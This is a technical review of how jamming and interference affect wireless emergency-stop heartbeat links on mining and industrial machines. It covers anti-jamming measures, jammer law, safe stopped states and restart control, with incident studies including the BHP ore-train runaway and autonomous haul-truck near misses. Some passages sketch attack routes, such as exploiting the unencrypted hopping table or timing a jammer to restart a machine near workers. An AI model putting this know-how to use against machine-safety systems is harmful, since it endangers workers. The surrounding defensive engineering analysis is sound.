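*Wireless Coexistence in Mining* describes a 2024 experiment by Sunderman, Coder and colleagues with a wearable push-button unit and a controller that stops a conveyor. The two devices communicate in the 2.4 GHz band, constantly changing frequency. The researchers put each device in a shielded box, connected the boxes with cables, and weakened the signals in small steps to simulate distance. At each setting, they watched the controller's safety relay for 30 seconds while a Wi-Fi access point transmitted as much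 data as it could.

Wi-Fi made the relay drop out intermittently at signal levels that were strong enough without it, and stronger Wi-Fi did so over a wider range of settings. The researchers saw only false trips, and the button never failed to send a real stop, which supports the 2022 analysis. However, they describe watching the relay but not pressing the button at every setting, so the experiment is stronger evidence of false trips than of the absence of missed stops. It also used ordinary Wi-Fi rather than a signal designed to block the link. *Coexistence Testing* (Mosleh, Yoza Mitsuishi and colleagues, 2024) found consistent results between cabled and over-the-air tests of a commercial emergency stop, so using cables was probably not a serious weakness of the experiment.

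Purchasers may soon have a scale for comparing products. The draft second edition of IEC 62745 adds a table of levels of protection against jamming in an annex. The same annex has a table that rates how hard the radio signal is to identify and track.

### What resists jamming and interference

#### More link margin

Link margin is the amount by which the received signal exceeds the minimum the receiver needs. A designer can increase it by shortening the distance, positioning the antenna better or raising the transmitter power. The weakest signal that Beuster and colleagues considered usable in their roaming tests is equivalent to the signal at 67 m in open space, whereas IO-Link Wireless is rated for 10 m in a busy industrial hall. A device at 10 m with a clear view of the antenna would receive about 45 times as much power as one at 67 m.

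Margin helps against every kind of unwanted signal, including weak jamming, and it needs no extra equipment. But it shrinks as the operator walks away or steps behind a steel column, and a stronger or closer jammer can always overcome it. Distances calculated for open space are unreliable underground. Sunderman and colleagues note that some tunnels carry a signal further than open space would, while others weaken it. A tunnel that carries the heartbeat well may also carry interference well.

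#### Frequency hopping and spread spectrum

A frequency-hopping link changes channel many times a second, so a transmitter that occupies a few channels disrupts only some frames. IO-Link Wireless tries to deliver each message up to three times within 5 ms, each time on a different frequency. A 40 MHz Wi-Fi channel covers nearly half of the 2.4 GHz band. If the Wi-Fi transmits constantly and each attempt lands on a random frequency, all three attempts fail about 11% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a 20 MHz channel. Sunderman and colleagues also report an improvement when they narrowed the Wi-Fi channel from 40 to 20 MHz.

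IO-Link Wireless can also leave out the frequencies that a known Wi-Fi network uses. This doesn't work against Bluetooth, which also hops across the band. Hopping doesn't help against a jammer that covers the whole band, because no frequency is left clear. It is also much less useful if an attacker knows the sequence. Doebbert and colleagues point out that IO-Link Wireless sends its hopping table unencrypted when a device joins, and suggest encrypting the table or sending it over a short-range link.

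Direct-sequence spread spectrum spreads every bit over a much wider band, using a code that the receiver also has. When the receiver reverses the spreading, the wanted signal adds up and most of the unwanted power does not. Spreading by a factor of 100 lets the link tolerate up to about 100 times as much unwanted power, but the link then sends data 100 times more slowly than the same bandwidth would otherwise allow. This suits heartbeats because they contain so little data. A 128-bit frame sent at 12,800 bits per second takes 10 ms, which fits easily into a 100 ms interval. Strong enough interference still blocks the link, and it can overload the receiver's input before the receiver reverses the spreading.

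#### A second band or path

A remote station with two radios can send every frame, including the state of the button, on two bands, so that the machine keeps running if one copy gets through. Metro train control uses a similar arrangement. *CBTC and WiFi* (2025), from the French spectrum agency ANFR, describes double radio access points along the track and modems at both ends of each train, so that interference at one point need not stop the train.

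Moving a link to a different band is less effective than adding a second band. *Coexistence and Safety of Wireless Systems In Mining* (Jacksha, 2023) reports the first results of the NIOSH project, which include nuisance stops on both bands it examined. A fast data signal tripped one maker's emergency stop at 2,450 MHz, and a hand-held radio tripped another maker's at 915 MHz. Both products used frequency hopping.

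Using two radio bands protects against a source that affects only one of them, but not against two jammers, a jammer that covers both bands, or the failure of a shared part such as the battery. An infra-red link would be a more independent second path because radio jamming does not affect it, but it needs a reasonably clear view between the operator and the machine.

#### Directional antennas

If the operator always stands in roughly the same area, the base station can use an antenna that receives more strongly from that area. If it receives ten times as much power from there as from elsewhere, the formula gives a *J*/*S* ten times smaller for a source outside the area. Moving that source about three times further away would give the same improvement.

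A directional antenna doesn't help if the jammer is in the same direction as the operator. A fixed one also works poorly on a vehicle, because every turn points it somewhere else, and where a bystander might press a stop button from any side. Indoors, walls and machinery can reflect unwanted signals into the direction the antenna favours. Receivers with several antennas can adjust to some of these changes. The survey *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) lists methods that combine the antennas' signals so that the jamming largely cancels out, but these require more processing power than a simple base station has.

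#### Licensed private networks

Any device that follows the rules may use the 2.4 GHz band, so a plant needs a licence for another band to have a right to a quiet channel. Beuster and colleagues timed an emergency stop on a private 5G network in the 3.7 to 3.8 GHz band, which Germany reserves for private local networks. Visitors' phones and the neighbours' Wi-Fi don't transmit there, and if somebody else does, the plant can complain to the regulator.

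A licence keeps out only lawful users, so it greatly reduces accidental interference but does little to stop an attacker. The 2021 survey describes mobile networks as still vulnerable to jamming, mainly because they lack practical protection at the level of the radio signal.

Plants that stay in shared bands can get part of the benefit by managing their own transmitters. Jacksha, Sunderman and Bissonette (2023), in *Wireless Coexistence*, report that mines often forbid other systems to use the channels their safety equipment depends on. IEC's *Industrial networks* (2025) sets out procedures for this management, from planning to maintenance. Jacksha and Coder (2026), in *Awareness, misconceptions and management of wireless coexistence in mining*, argue that such planning can remove most of the fears that keep mines from adopting wireless systems. Their argument is reasonable for accidental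 interference, but a channel plan does not prevent deliberate jamming.

#### Jamming detection

Detecting jamming lets people know why the machine stopped and can give them advance warning while the jamming is still too weak to break the link, but it does not help frames get through. Doebbert and colleagues recommend a separate listening device to detect jamming because they see no way for the protocol itself to counter it.

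Recent jamming detectors are accurate in the conditions they were built for. In *CITADEL*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) examine how the radio channel alters each part of a Wi-Fi signal. Their system detected all jamming of the kinds it had learned and flagged 97.1% of samples from 15 unfamiliar scenarios as unknown. A quick first check flagged 8.6% of harmless samples, mostly because people moving about disturb the channel much as weak jamming does, but the full system raised false alarms on only 0.4%. The researchers treat complete loss of the link as trivial to detect, and a heartbeat timer already detects it.

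Such a detector can't replace the timer, because each sample consists of 32 packets, which take about eight seconds to arrive at the experiment's rate of roughly four a second. *Fast Detection of Burst Jamming for Delay-Sensitive Internet-of-Things Applications* (2022) similarly criticizes earlier methods for reacting too slowly to short bursts, because they assume that jamming is either always present or entirely absent. The detector would also raise false alarms. If it checked a new sample with every packet, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean about 58 harmless samples flagged an hour. Many of them would overlap and belong to the same disturbance, but a machine that stopped at every alarm would still lose a lot of working time.

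#### Encryption and authentication

Encryption and authentication codes are useful only after the receiver has decoded the frame, so they can't help when jamming prevents decoding. An authentication code also makes the frame longer and so slightly more likely to be lost. With 0.1% of bits wrong, adding a 32-bit code to a 128-bit frame raises the share of lost frames from 12% to 15%. The one exception is encrypting the hopping sequence, which makes the link harder for a jammer to follow.

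Authentication is still essential to guard against forged heartbeats, but strict limits on failed codes can make interference more disruptive. In the scheme Doebbert and colleagues describe, the master rejects a device after three failed attempts, and someone then has to reconfigure the device. They calculate that allowing ten attempts would still keep an attacker's chance of guessing a 32-bit code below one in 100 million. A designer can therefore tolerate more damaged frames without making forgery a realistic threat, provided the timeout still stops the machine.

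### The law on jammers

In the United States, the Communications Act prohibits deliberate interference with authorised radio communications, and federal law bans the sale and use of jammers, even on private property, with narrow exceptions for the federal government. In the European Union, the Radio Equipment Directive requires radio equipment to avoid harmful interference. Jammers can't meet this requirement, so nobody may place them on the ordinary market. National laws generally forbid their use, with exceptions for some public authorities.

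Victims of accidental interference have less protection. Jacksha explains that under US rules, an unlicensed device may not cause harmful interference and must accept any it receives. So if a neighbour's lawful Wi-Fi trips a mine's emergency stop, the mine has to solve the problem itself. Underground, the rules allow tunnel radio systems to use any frequency without the usual emission limits, as long as the system stays entirely within the mine. Signals there may be stronger and less predictable than on the surface, so an emergency stop that worked well above ground needs checking again before anyone relies on it below.

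## Choosing a stopped state that is safe and lasts

A strong enough jammer can break any radio link, so a heartbeat system will sooner or later stop its machine unexpectedly. The design relies on the machine being safe when it stops and staying safe until somebody arrives. This is plainly true of a conveyor on a flat floor, but it may not be true of a loaded train on a slope or a two-legged robot. The designer has to check this before deciding how the machine should respond to a lost signal.

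### Questions to ask about the stopped machine

The designer should first ask whether the machine holds its position without power. Most hoists and many vehicles have a brake that an electromagnet or oil pressure holds open against a spring. When power is lost, the spring closes the brake and keeps it closed indefinitely. Other machines need power to keep holding. A lifting magnet drops its steel plate when the current stops, a vacuum gripper loses its load as air leaks in, and an arm held up by a motor sinks when the drive switches off.

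A machine that reliably stays stopped can still be in the way, for example across an emergency exit, on a level crossing or in the only lane of a ramp. Driverless taxis blocked traffic in San Francisco in July 2026. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that Waymo's cars ran out of charge over the holiday and blocked traffic. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that the cars had been idling in gridlock and that the blockage lasted for hours. These cars stopped because of flat batteries, not a lost connection. But a taxi that had to halt wherever it lost its signal would block a street in the same way, and someone jamming the signal could choose the street. A car with a flat battery also can't move out of an ambulance's way, even if somebody restores its connection.

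The stop may come when the machine is halfway through an action. If a press stops with someone's hand in it, the hand stays trapped, so rescuers need a way to open the press without power. A ladle of molten metal that stops while tilted keeps pouring. Ding and colleagues describe a milder case in their humanoid robot cell, where a stop during handling can leave the workpiece in an unknown position.

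### The brakes that released after an hour

In 2018 an ore train in Western Australia stopped automatically when its communication cable failed, stood still for an hour and then ran away. The fullest account is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022). The equipment on the train responded to the lost signal much as a heartbeat receiver does, although the cause was a cable failure rather than jamming.

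A conventional train brake uses a pipe of compressed air that runs the length of the train. When the pressure falls, a valve on each car applies that car's brakes, so a burst pipe stops the train just as a cut wire stops a machine. The mining company BHP had added an electronic system to this air brake. A cable carried power and brake commands to a control device on every car, so all the cars braked at once. The air pipe stayed fully charged while the electronic brakes were on, which let the air tanks on the cars refill.

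On 5 November a single driver was taking 268 loaded cars and four locomotives towards Port Hedland. The train weighed about 42,500 tonnes and was nearly 2.9 km long. At 3:38 a.m., on a downhill stretch, a cable connector between two cars near the front separated. The control devices behind the break lost contact with the lead locomotive and applied the emergency brakes, and the train stopped about two minutes later.

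The train now stood on a gradient of 1.5%, where gravity pulled it downhill with a force equal to the weight of about 640 tonnes. Behind the break, only the electronic brakes held the cars, and each control device kept its brake on with its own battery. The devices followed an Association of American Railroads standard under which a device shuts down after an hour with neither power from the cable nor a signal from the locomotive. This saves the batteries of parked trains and disconnected cars. The air pipe then controls the brakes, which stay on if the pipe is empty and release if it is charged.

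BHP's procedure required the driver to move the brake handle to its emergency position, which would have emptied the pipe, but the driver left this step out. The driver applied the locomotives' own brakes and climbed down at 3:53 to set the handbrakes car by car, in the dark, along a steep bank of ballast. A maintenance gang came to help but mistakenly started on an empty train that had stopped on the next track. The driver had worked past more than a hundred cars by 4:38, when the hour ran out and air began to hiss out of the brakes.

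The train rolled away with nobody on board. Its automatic protection system detected the movement and sent a brake command, then sent more when the train passed a red signal and exceeded the speed limit. All these commands went to the electronic brakes, which no longer responded behind the break, and the protection system could not empty the brake pipe. Controllers told the drivers of other trains to stop, get out and move to a safe place. The runaway reached 162 km/h on a line where loaded trains are limited to 60 km/h. After about 91 km, the controllers deliberately derailed it at a crossover. The derailment destroyed two locomotives, 245 cars and 2 km of track, but injured nobody.

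BHP had received a warning in March 2017, when another driver a few kilometres away left the pipe charged after a similar fault and the train happened not to roll. BHP's staff reproduced the fault the next day, and the brake supplier confirmed the 60-minute shutdown. BHP changed its instructions to drivers about a week later, but it did not clearly explain why the handle mattered, and it did not add this kind of brake fault to its risk assessment as a cause of runaways. Other drivers had left out the same step before, according to ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022).

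Stopping the train was the correct first response to losing contact with most of its brakes. The danger came from a second timer, which released the brakes after an hour without contact. A longer timer would only have postponed the problem. In BHP's earlier trials, control devices without power from the cable began to cut out after about 11 hours because their batteries were low.

A stop that depends on a battery, a running program or a timer lasts only as long as they do. A designer therefore has to list everything that keeps the machine still and work out what happens to each item after a night or a long weekend without power or signal. Someone who knows only the heartbeat link could easily miss a failure like BHP's, because the one-hour limit was in a standard for train brakes and the charged pipe belonged to a different system.

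The backup should also engage without anyone having to remember it. ATSB's *Recovery controls* describes BHP's remedy, software that gives the protection system access to every braking mode on the train. While BHP was installing it, drivers had to fill in a form and confirm their actions with train control before they left the cab. Emptying the brake pipe automatically whenever the cable fails would be more direct, but the crew would then have to recharge the pipe every time a connector came loose.

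### The fail-passive gap

A spring brake stays closed without power, but a walking robot that loses power falls, perhaps onto someone. To stand still safely, the robot needs power, working sensors and a program that keeps it balanced. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this mismatch with the machine safety standards the fail-passive gap.

Their August 2026 study traces the gap to one part of the system. They surrounded a Unitree G1 humanoid with conventional safety equipment and compared the result with a Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop. In the reference design, two contactors cut the power, with about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. The whole chain, from button to contactors, has about 7, well within the limit for SIL 3. On the humanoid, the robot's own software replaces the contactors and runs on an ordinary computer without a safety rating. Nobody has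 established how often it fails dangerously, so the whole chain has no rating either, however good the light curtain and safety controller are.

The robot also can't stop faster simply by braking harder, because stopping too abruptly can topple it. It can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground. If the stop command comes while one foot is in the air, the robot first has to put that foot down in the right place and then settle. The designer has to plan for this slower case, because a person can step through the light curtain at any point in the robot's stride.

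Ding and colleagues give this timing budget for a stop:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| The input module passes the signal on | 4–10 ms |
| The safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| The stop message crosses the radio link | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms if the watchdog has to expire |
| The robot's receiver handles the message | 5–20 ms |
| The robot comes to a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s |

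They put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. The longest times add up to this figure only if the radio delay is 39 ms, as it is when the link works. If the link fails just as somebody breaks the light beam, the robot doesn't begin to stop until the watchdog times out, and the total rises to nearly 1.3 seconds. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning light curtains, uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. At that speed a person covers about 1.8 m in the shorter time and 2 m in the longer one. Both distances exceed the shorter side of the 3 by 1.5 m cell, and the robot may be walking towards the person meanwhile.

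The researchers tested the response to lost communication by cutting the link in four ways, three times each. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, disconnected the wired network behind the access point, and stopped the safety controller. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. The researchers consider this consistent with their time budget, but the 192 ms watchdog and one-second stop add up to just under 1.2 seconds, about a tenth of a second less than the slowest trial. A safety distance based on the one-second figure alone would be too short.

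Twelve successes can't establish how rarely the response fails. All four methods also cut the link completely, so none of them imitated a weak jammer that lets some messages through. Ding and colleagues left several other quantities for later work:

- how the stopping distance grows with walking speed;
- how often the system stops the robot needlessly;
- how much packet loss the watchdog tolerates;
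- how often the balancing software fails, during a stop or afterwards.

The last of these matters for as long as the robot stands. Like the brakes on the ore cars, the robot uses battery power to hold its position, and it will fall when the battery runs out. So standing is better treated as an intermediate state. Once steady, the robot could sit down or lower itself onto a support, or a person could secure it to a frame, well before the charge runs low.

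### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Two groups working with the G1 robot have trained neural networks to predict, from the robot's current posture and motion, whether it would survive a stop.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, recorded a humanoid robot picking an object off a conveyor cart, carrying it away and putting it down. They then loaded moments from the recordings into a simulator, triggered a stop from each one, and checked whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. The robot failed in about 35% of the moments they sampled evenly from the real runs. The risk was highest during picking up and putting down. In their simulated task, failures typically occurred when the robot's legs were still but its upper body struck something on the way to the resting posture, so a stop can be dangerous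 even if the robot keeps its balance.

On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor missed 5.9% of the unsafe moments and raised false alarms in 30.0% of the safe ones. In simulation, it became less reliable when the floor had more grip than in its training, missing about 25% of unsafe moments, because a robot that brakes hard on a grippy floor tends to trip.

Sun and colleagues argue that such a monitor can satisfy SIL 2, since a stricter setting recognised more than 99% of unsafe states. The argument is weak, because the 99% comes from simulation, where the same setting rejected 38% of safe states, and because SIL 2 limits the dangerous failures of the complete safety function, which includes stopping the robot as well as predicting that a state is unsafe. Three of the same authors are more cautious in the later Siemens study, where they say that a monitor of this kind does not by itself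 supply the figures certification requires.

Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping program together with two estimates of whether it will succeed. If both estimates are favourable for five readings in a row (a tenth of a second), the robot tries to stop upright. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the joints only resist movement, and is allowed to fall.

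In simulation, the stopping program kept the robot upright in 96.4% of 179,650 trials, each started from a moment of recorded human movement. It succeeded more than 94% of the time below 2 m/s but was much less reliable between 2 and 3 m/s. In a separate set of 16,161 simulated stops, the two estimates wrongly approved 31 of the 797 that failed. They also rejected about 10% of the stops that succeeded, so a robot following them would sometimes have gone down when it could have stayed on its feet.

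Long and colleagues also tried five movements on the real robot, 30 times each. In the hardest, 28 of the 30 stops failed, as the estimates had predicted, while the three easiest had one to three failures each. However, the researchers had not recorded the robot's posture, and they inferred the falls from the output of the estimates. The trial is therefore much weaker evidence that the estimates are right than the simulation is.

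For a machine on a heartbeat link, a prediction is most useful before the signal disappears, because the timeout can expire in any phase of a movement and a jammer who is watching can time the jamming for a bad one. Sun and colleagues propose that the monitor trigger the stop itself before the robot enters a state it can't stop from. At the accuracy they measured on the real robot, this would interrupt a lot of harmless work. A cruder rule would be to keep the robot below 2 m/s whenever it depends on the radio, and to plan its arm movements so that the path to the resting posture is always clear.

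### Finishing the movement, pulling aside or lowering the load

Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the possibility that, in some states, an immediate stop would fail but continuing briefly would bring the robot back to a state from which it could stop. Many machines without legs can also be in such states, and designers have looked for gentler responses to a lost signal than an immediate halt.

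Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in the Automation World trade magazine article *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that teams approve exit states in advance for robots that lose their authorisation to act. Stopping a physical action midway can create a hazard of its own. Plants may already have some suitable exits, defined by PackML, a common set of operating states for packaging machines, by ISA-88, a standard for batch production, or by the positions that valves take when they lose power. Gill-Lakhowal advises teams to check that these exits cover every action, and to document who approved each one and how quickly a withdrawal of authorisation reaches the motors.

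The article also distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard. If a robot's permission lapses while nothing is wrong, it can reasonably put down the part it is holding, but not if somebody is in its way. A heartbeat receiver can't tell these situations apart, because jamming that blocks the heartbeat would also block the signal from the stop button. An exit that follows a loss of signal therefore has to be safe even if somebody pressed the button just as the signal was lost.

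The main options differ in how much of the machine has to keep working:

| Response to a lost signal | Where it helps | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | The stopped machine holds without power and blocks nobody | The brakes |
| Finish the movement | Stopping midway would leave a robot off balance or a part half inserted | The drives, their controller and obstacle detection |
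| Pull aside | The machine would block a road, a ramp or an exit | Steering, positioning and obstacle detection |
| Lower the load | The grip on the load needs power or pressure | The hoist and a check that nobody is underneath |

Lowering the load automatically is often the wrong choice. A hoist with a spring brake can hold its load safely until someone arrives, whereas lowering it could crush a person who has walked underneath. A vacuum lifter's grip weakens with time, however, so it has to put the load down before its grip fails. A designer should give it enough reserve vacuum to do so and keep people out of the area below.

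Road vehicles are usually expected to pull over. Sun and colleagues cite this as an example of a minimum risk condition, the car industry's term for a stopped state in which the remaining risk is acceptable. Pulling over would keep a lane open for ambulances, but the car has to locate the roadside and check that it is free. This is harder if the jammer also blocks satellite positioning, and a car with a nearly flat battery may not reach the roadside.

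Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that humanoids should assess the context and slow down, change route or pause, rather than default to a full emergency stop. This approach makes sense for everyday disturbances, such as a person walking past at some distance. It is less convincing as a response to a lost stop link, because it relies on the robot's software to choose the right response, and faulty software is one reason to have a stop button.

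### The cost of moving for longer

Every alternative to an immediate halt keeps a jammed machine moving for longer. The warehouse vehicle from the timing calculations drives at 2 m/s and has a timeout of 300 ms. If somebody presses the button while a jammer blocks the link, the vehicle comes to rest within 1.7 m and about 1.4 seconds. If it instead slows to 0.5 m/s when the timeout expires and spends ten seconds pulling out of the aisle before it brakes, it travels about 6.7 m and stays in motion for more than 11 seconds. A person who presses the button at the start has no working radio stop during that time.

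An exit manoeuvre gives up the main guarantee of a heartbeat link, that the stop begins within about one timeout of the press. It also lets a jammer trigger ten seconds of movement at any time. An exit is therefore justified only where an immediate halt is clearly more dangerous and something other than the radio link protects people along the way. In practice, this protection means on-board obstacle detection with a suitable safety rating, and stop buttons on the machine that still work immediately. If a stop frame gets through during the exit, it should end the manoeuvre, unless halting at that point would cause the hazard the exit is meant to avoid.

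The exit also needs a time limit that the machine's ordinary software can't extend. A separate hardware timer can start when the heartbeat fails and apply the spring brakes when time runs out, whether or not the vehicle has reached the side of the aisle. On a humanoid, such a timer can't simply cut the power, so the limit would depend on the same uncertified software as the stop itself.

The new Machinery Regulation leaves limited room for these manoeuvres. It requires a remote-controlled mobile machine to stop immediately when its validation signal fails, which seems to rule out a ten-second drive to the side. A manufacturer could try to count the drive as part of the specified time before the stop, but would then have to justify a timeout of more than ten seconds to whoever assesses the machine.

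## Controlling the restart when the signal returns

If a machine can restart as soon as the signal returns, it may start while people are closer to it than they are during normal work. People keep away from a running machine, but once it has stood still for a few minutes, a mechanic walks up to look for the fault or a driver climbs to the cab to move it by hand.

People near the machine can't predict when the signal will return. A neighbour's transmitter may switch off, a repair crew may plug a cable back in, or an attacker may turn off a jammer. The claim that jamming can only make a heartbeat machine stop holds only if the machine stays stopped when the signal returns. If it resumes by itself, an attacker who is watching can jam the signal to stop it, wait for somebody to approach, and then switch the jammer off to set it moving, without forging any frames. According to the longer press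 account, the Christmas Creek truck also reversed only after its Wi-Fi came back.

### The restart sequence

A controlled restart has four steps:

1. The base station latches the stop, so the machine stays still whatever the radio does.
2. The remote station and the base station re-establish the link.
3. The base station waits for a neutral frame, which contains no command to move.
4. A person checks the area, resets the stop and then gives a separate start command.

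#### Latching a stop that nobody triggered

After an ordinary emergency stop, the button stays pressed, and ISO 13850 requires that no start command take effect until somebody releases it. When the signal is lost, there may be no pressed button, so the base station has to store the stop itself, in a form that survives a power cut. It should treat every loss of signal as if somebody had pressed the button, because somebody may have done so while the link was down.

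#### The neutral frame

Suppose a crane operator is holding the "lower" lever when the signal fails, and keeps holding it after the load stops. When the signal returns four seconds later, the first frame contains the command to lower. If the base station obeyed it, the load would start moving without warning.

The draft second edition of IEC 62745 covers recovery from a lost signal, a power cut or a battery change. Neither switching on the remote station nor restoring the link may activate an output that controls a hazardous operation. To start or resume such an operation, the operator must take a deliberate action, such as releasing a control and pressing it again. Until a neutral frame arrives, the base station must ignore every command that could activate such an output.

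The crane stays still until the operator releases the lever and pushes it again. Releasing the lever returns it to the centre, which produces neutral frames. If interference destroys all the neutral frames, the crane still doesn't move, and the operator has to release the lever again. A neutral frame also counts as a valid signal, so it restarts the timeout. The base station can monitor the link for as long as necessary before it lets anything move.

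But a neutral frame shows only that the operator's controls are at rest, not whether anyone is standing next to the machine. It also does little for a driverless truck, whose next movement comes from a stored task rather than a lever. The equivalent is to suspend the task when the truck stops and wait for the control system to issue a new one after the reset.

The truck should also discard any command that the control system sent before the reset, because a recovering network may deliver messages it has been holding. *Autonomous mobile machines in mines using 5G enabled operational safety principles* (Malm, Pakkala and Heikkilä, 2023), a report from the Finnish research centre VTT, lists correct messages in the wrong order, such as start and stop, among the dangerous communication failures.

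#### The check and the reset

IDEC's *Intended resetting* notes that ISO 13850 requires a machine's instructions to tell users to look for the cause of an emergency stop before releasing the button. The same check makes sense after a lost signal, even when people suspect the network caused it.

Under the EUR-Lex version of the Machinery Regulation, a machine must not start unexpectedly when its network connection returns. Before any start, the operator must be able to ensure that the danger zone is empty, or the control system must prevent starting while somebody is in it. If neither is possible, the machine must warn people and give them time to leave or to prevent the start. For mobile machines, the Regulation requires this warning only before reversing.

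Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up, so before working on a machine, a mechanic also has to isolate it from its power and lock the isolator. IDEC, which makes emergency stop switches, recommends models that each worker can lock with a personal padlock. This keeps a colleague from resetting the stop too early, but it doesn't isolate the power. People still leave out such precautions. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly incident report* (2025) records a worker who entered an active autonomous zone in a mine without proper lockout or exclusion zones.

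### Two haul trucks in Western Australia

*Significant Incident Report No. 286*, issued in May 2021 by DMIRS, the state's mines regulator, describes a near miss in which two driverless haul trucks drove off as two operators were about to board them.

A trailer that provided wireless coverage for the trucks had failed. The two trucks stopped, and the mine sent the operators to recover them manually. Staff believed that the failure had cut off both manned and driverless vehicles and that none of the driverless trucks could resume work, so someone gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area.

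The operators were already beside the trucks when the last vehicle that had lost communication was taken out of the system. Both trucks sounded their horns twice and moved forward. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other jumped clear as the second truck drove past.

Nearby light vehicles had lost communication, but the two trucks never had. The control system had put a safety bubble around the light vehicles, and the trucks were not allowed to enter it. The trucks were waiting in "exception mode", in which a truck carries out its last command once the obstacle has gone. They were not suspended, so they were not safe to approach. Deactivating the last light vehicle removed the bubble, which acted as a start command for both trucks, although the people at the mine thought the trucks couldn't move.

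The trucks were able to restart because the stop was not latched. A neutral frame would not have helped, because the trucks' own links were working and did not need to be re-established. Nobody checked the area before the restart, because nobody knew that removing a light vehicle would make the trucks move again. The horn worked and gave the operators just enough time. The European rule on warnings would not have required the horn, because the trucks were driving forward.

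Lights on the trucks showed their mode, but the operators did not look at them. DMIRS suggests that earlier communication faults may have made the operators less alert to the danger. It tells mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. That still relies on a person under time pressure reading a light correctly. It would be safer for operators to trigger the truck's remote stop before they leave their own vehicle. The truck would then be in the halted state of ISO 17757, which only an operator can end.

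### A truck and an excavator in Queensland

The second incident happened in August 2023 at the Goonyella coal mine, according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly. Driverless trucks there shared a circuit with an excavator that had an operator in its cab. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) gives the sequence of events.

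The circuit lost communication while a truck stood in position near the excavator. The excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. As the operator was returning to the cab, communication resumed and the truck began to reverse towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom out of the way in time, and the collision damaged a hydraulic cylinder on the excavator's arm. Nobody was hurt.

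The truck was about to reverse when it stopped, and reversing was probably safe then. During the outage, the bucket came down and the operator climbed out, so reversing was no longer safe when the truck did it. A check before the restart is meant to catch such changes.

It is unclear from the inspectorate's account whether the truck resumed by itself or a controller released it. Either the latch was missing, or the controller reset the truck without an adequate check. In both cases, nothing held the truck back until the excavator's operator was in the seat and ready. The chief inspector, Jacques le Roux, told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects, so the restart probably worked as designed, and the fault probably lay in the design or the mine's procedure.

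The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate asks other mines whether an alarm sounds before start-up, and whether operators on the circuit must confirm by radio that they are ready. It also asks whether excavators could detect an empty seat. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union wants a stricter rule that no vehicle operates while a mine worker is on the ground in the area. After an outage, a mine could apply this rule by holding every truck until each person on the circuit has answered a call, preferably over a radio system that doesn't share equipment with the one that failed.

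### What manual reset costs

Sending a person to each machine is the most obvious way to make sure the area is clear, but it is slow with a large fleet. Suppose an outage stops 25 trucks, about as many as one controller supervises. Reaching, checking and resetting each truck on site takes ten minutes, while a controller with cameras needs one minute per truck.

| Method | Time until the last truck moves | Working time lost, all trucks together | Visits to a stopped truck |
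|---|---|---|---|
| One person on site | 4 hours 10 minutes | 54 hours | 25 |
| Five people on site | 50 minutes | 12.5 hours | 25 |
| One controller, remotely | 25 minutes | 5.4 hours | None |

Sending more people shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the number of visits, and every visit exposes somebody to traffic, rough ground and a truck that might move. The two operators in Western Australia were in danger only because the mine recovered its trucks by hand. DMIRS therefore asks mines to consider driving stopped trucks remotely or having them follow another vehicle.

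Manual reset is easier to justify for a single crane, where the operator is already nearby and can see the load. It also suits machines that rarely lose their signal. The warehouse fleet of 50 vehicles from the timing calculations would have 1.8 nuisance stops an hour with *N* = 3. At ten minutes each, these would take up 18 minutes of somebody's time every hour.

### Resetting from a distance

Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, interprets ISO 13850 in *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* as allowing a reset only at the device where the person triggered the stop, which rules out resetting an emergency stop button from a control room. Where that position doesn't give a full view of the area, the designer can add further reset devices, so that somebody also has to confirm from a second position that the area is clear.

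When a machine has stopped only because it lost the signal, there is no emergency stop button to release, and whether a remote reset is justified depends on how well the controller can see the area. For a remote start, the Machinery Regulation requires a view of the working area and functioning protective devices. The picture has to be live, because a camera that froze at the start of the outage would still show an empty road even if someone had since entered it. The system should therefore check the age of each image before it accepts a reset.

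Cameras also have blind spots, for example between a truck's wheels. Malm and colleagues describe a system that tracks the position of every person and manned vehicle in the hazardous zone and also has the worker walk to a safe place and press an acknowledgement button. They assign this function performance level d, which is fairly easy to reach with a switch or a light curtain but not with position tracking. Since an outage can interrupt the position reports, the controller should wait for a new one from everybody before allowing a restart.

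Tracking vehicles would not have been enough at Goonyella, because the excavator's position did not show that its operator had climbed out. The controller should also release trucks one at a time, because a button that restarts the whole fleet would be safe only if all 25 areas were clear at once.

### Resuming automatically after a brief loss

ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023), the standard for driverless industrial trucks, defines an automatic restart as one that happens without outside input and only after the conditions that stopped the truck have cleared. The Machinery Regulation also allows machines in automatic mode to restart without intervention, provided this creates no hazardous situation.

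The best argument for automatic resumption is that it allows a short timeout. Suppose the warehouse vehicle, driving at 2 m/s, loses its signal for two seconds. A timeout longer than the gap would let it travel 4 m without a working stop button. With a timeout of 300 ms, it travels 0.6 m, brakes for another metre and waits less than a second for the signal to return. If someone had to go to the vehicle after every such stop, the people running the warehouse would soon ask for a longer timeout.

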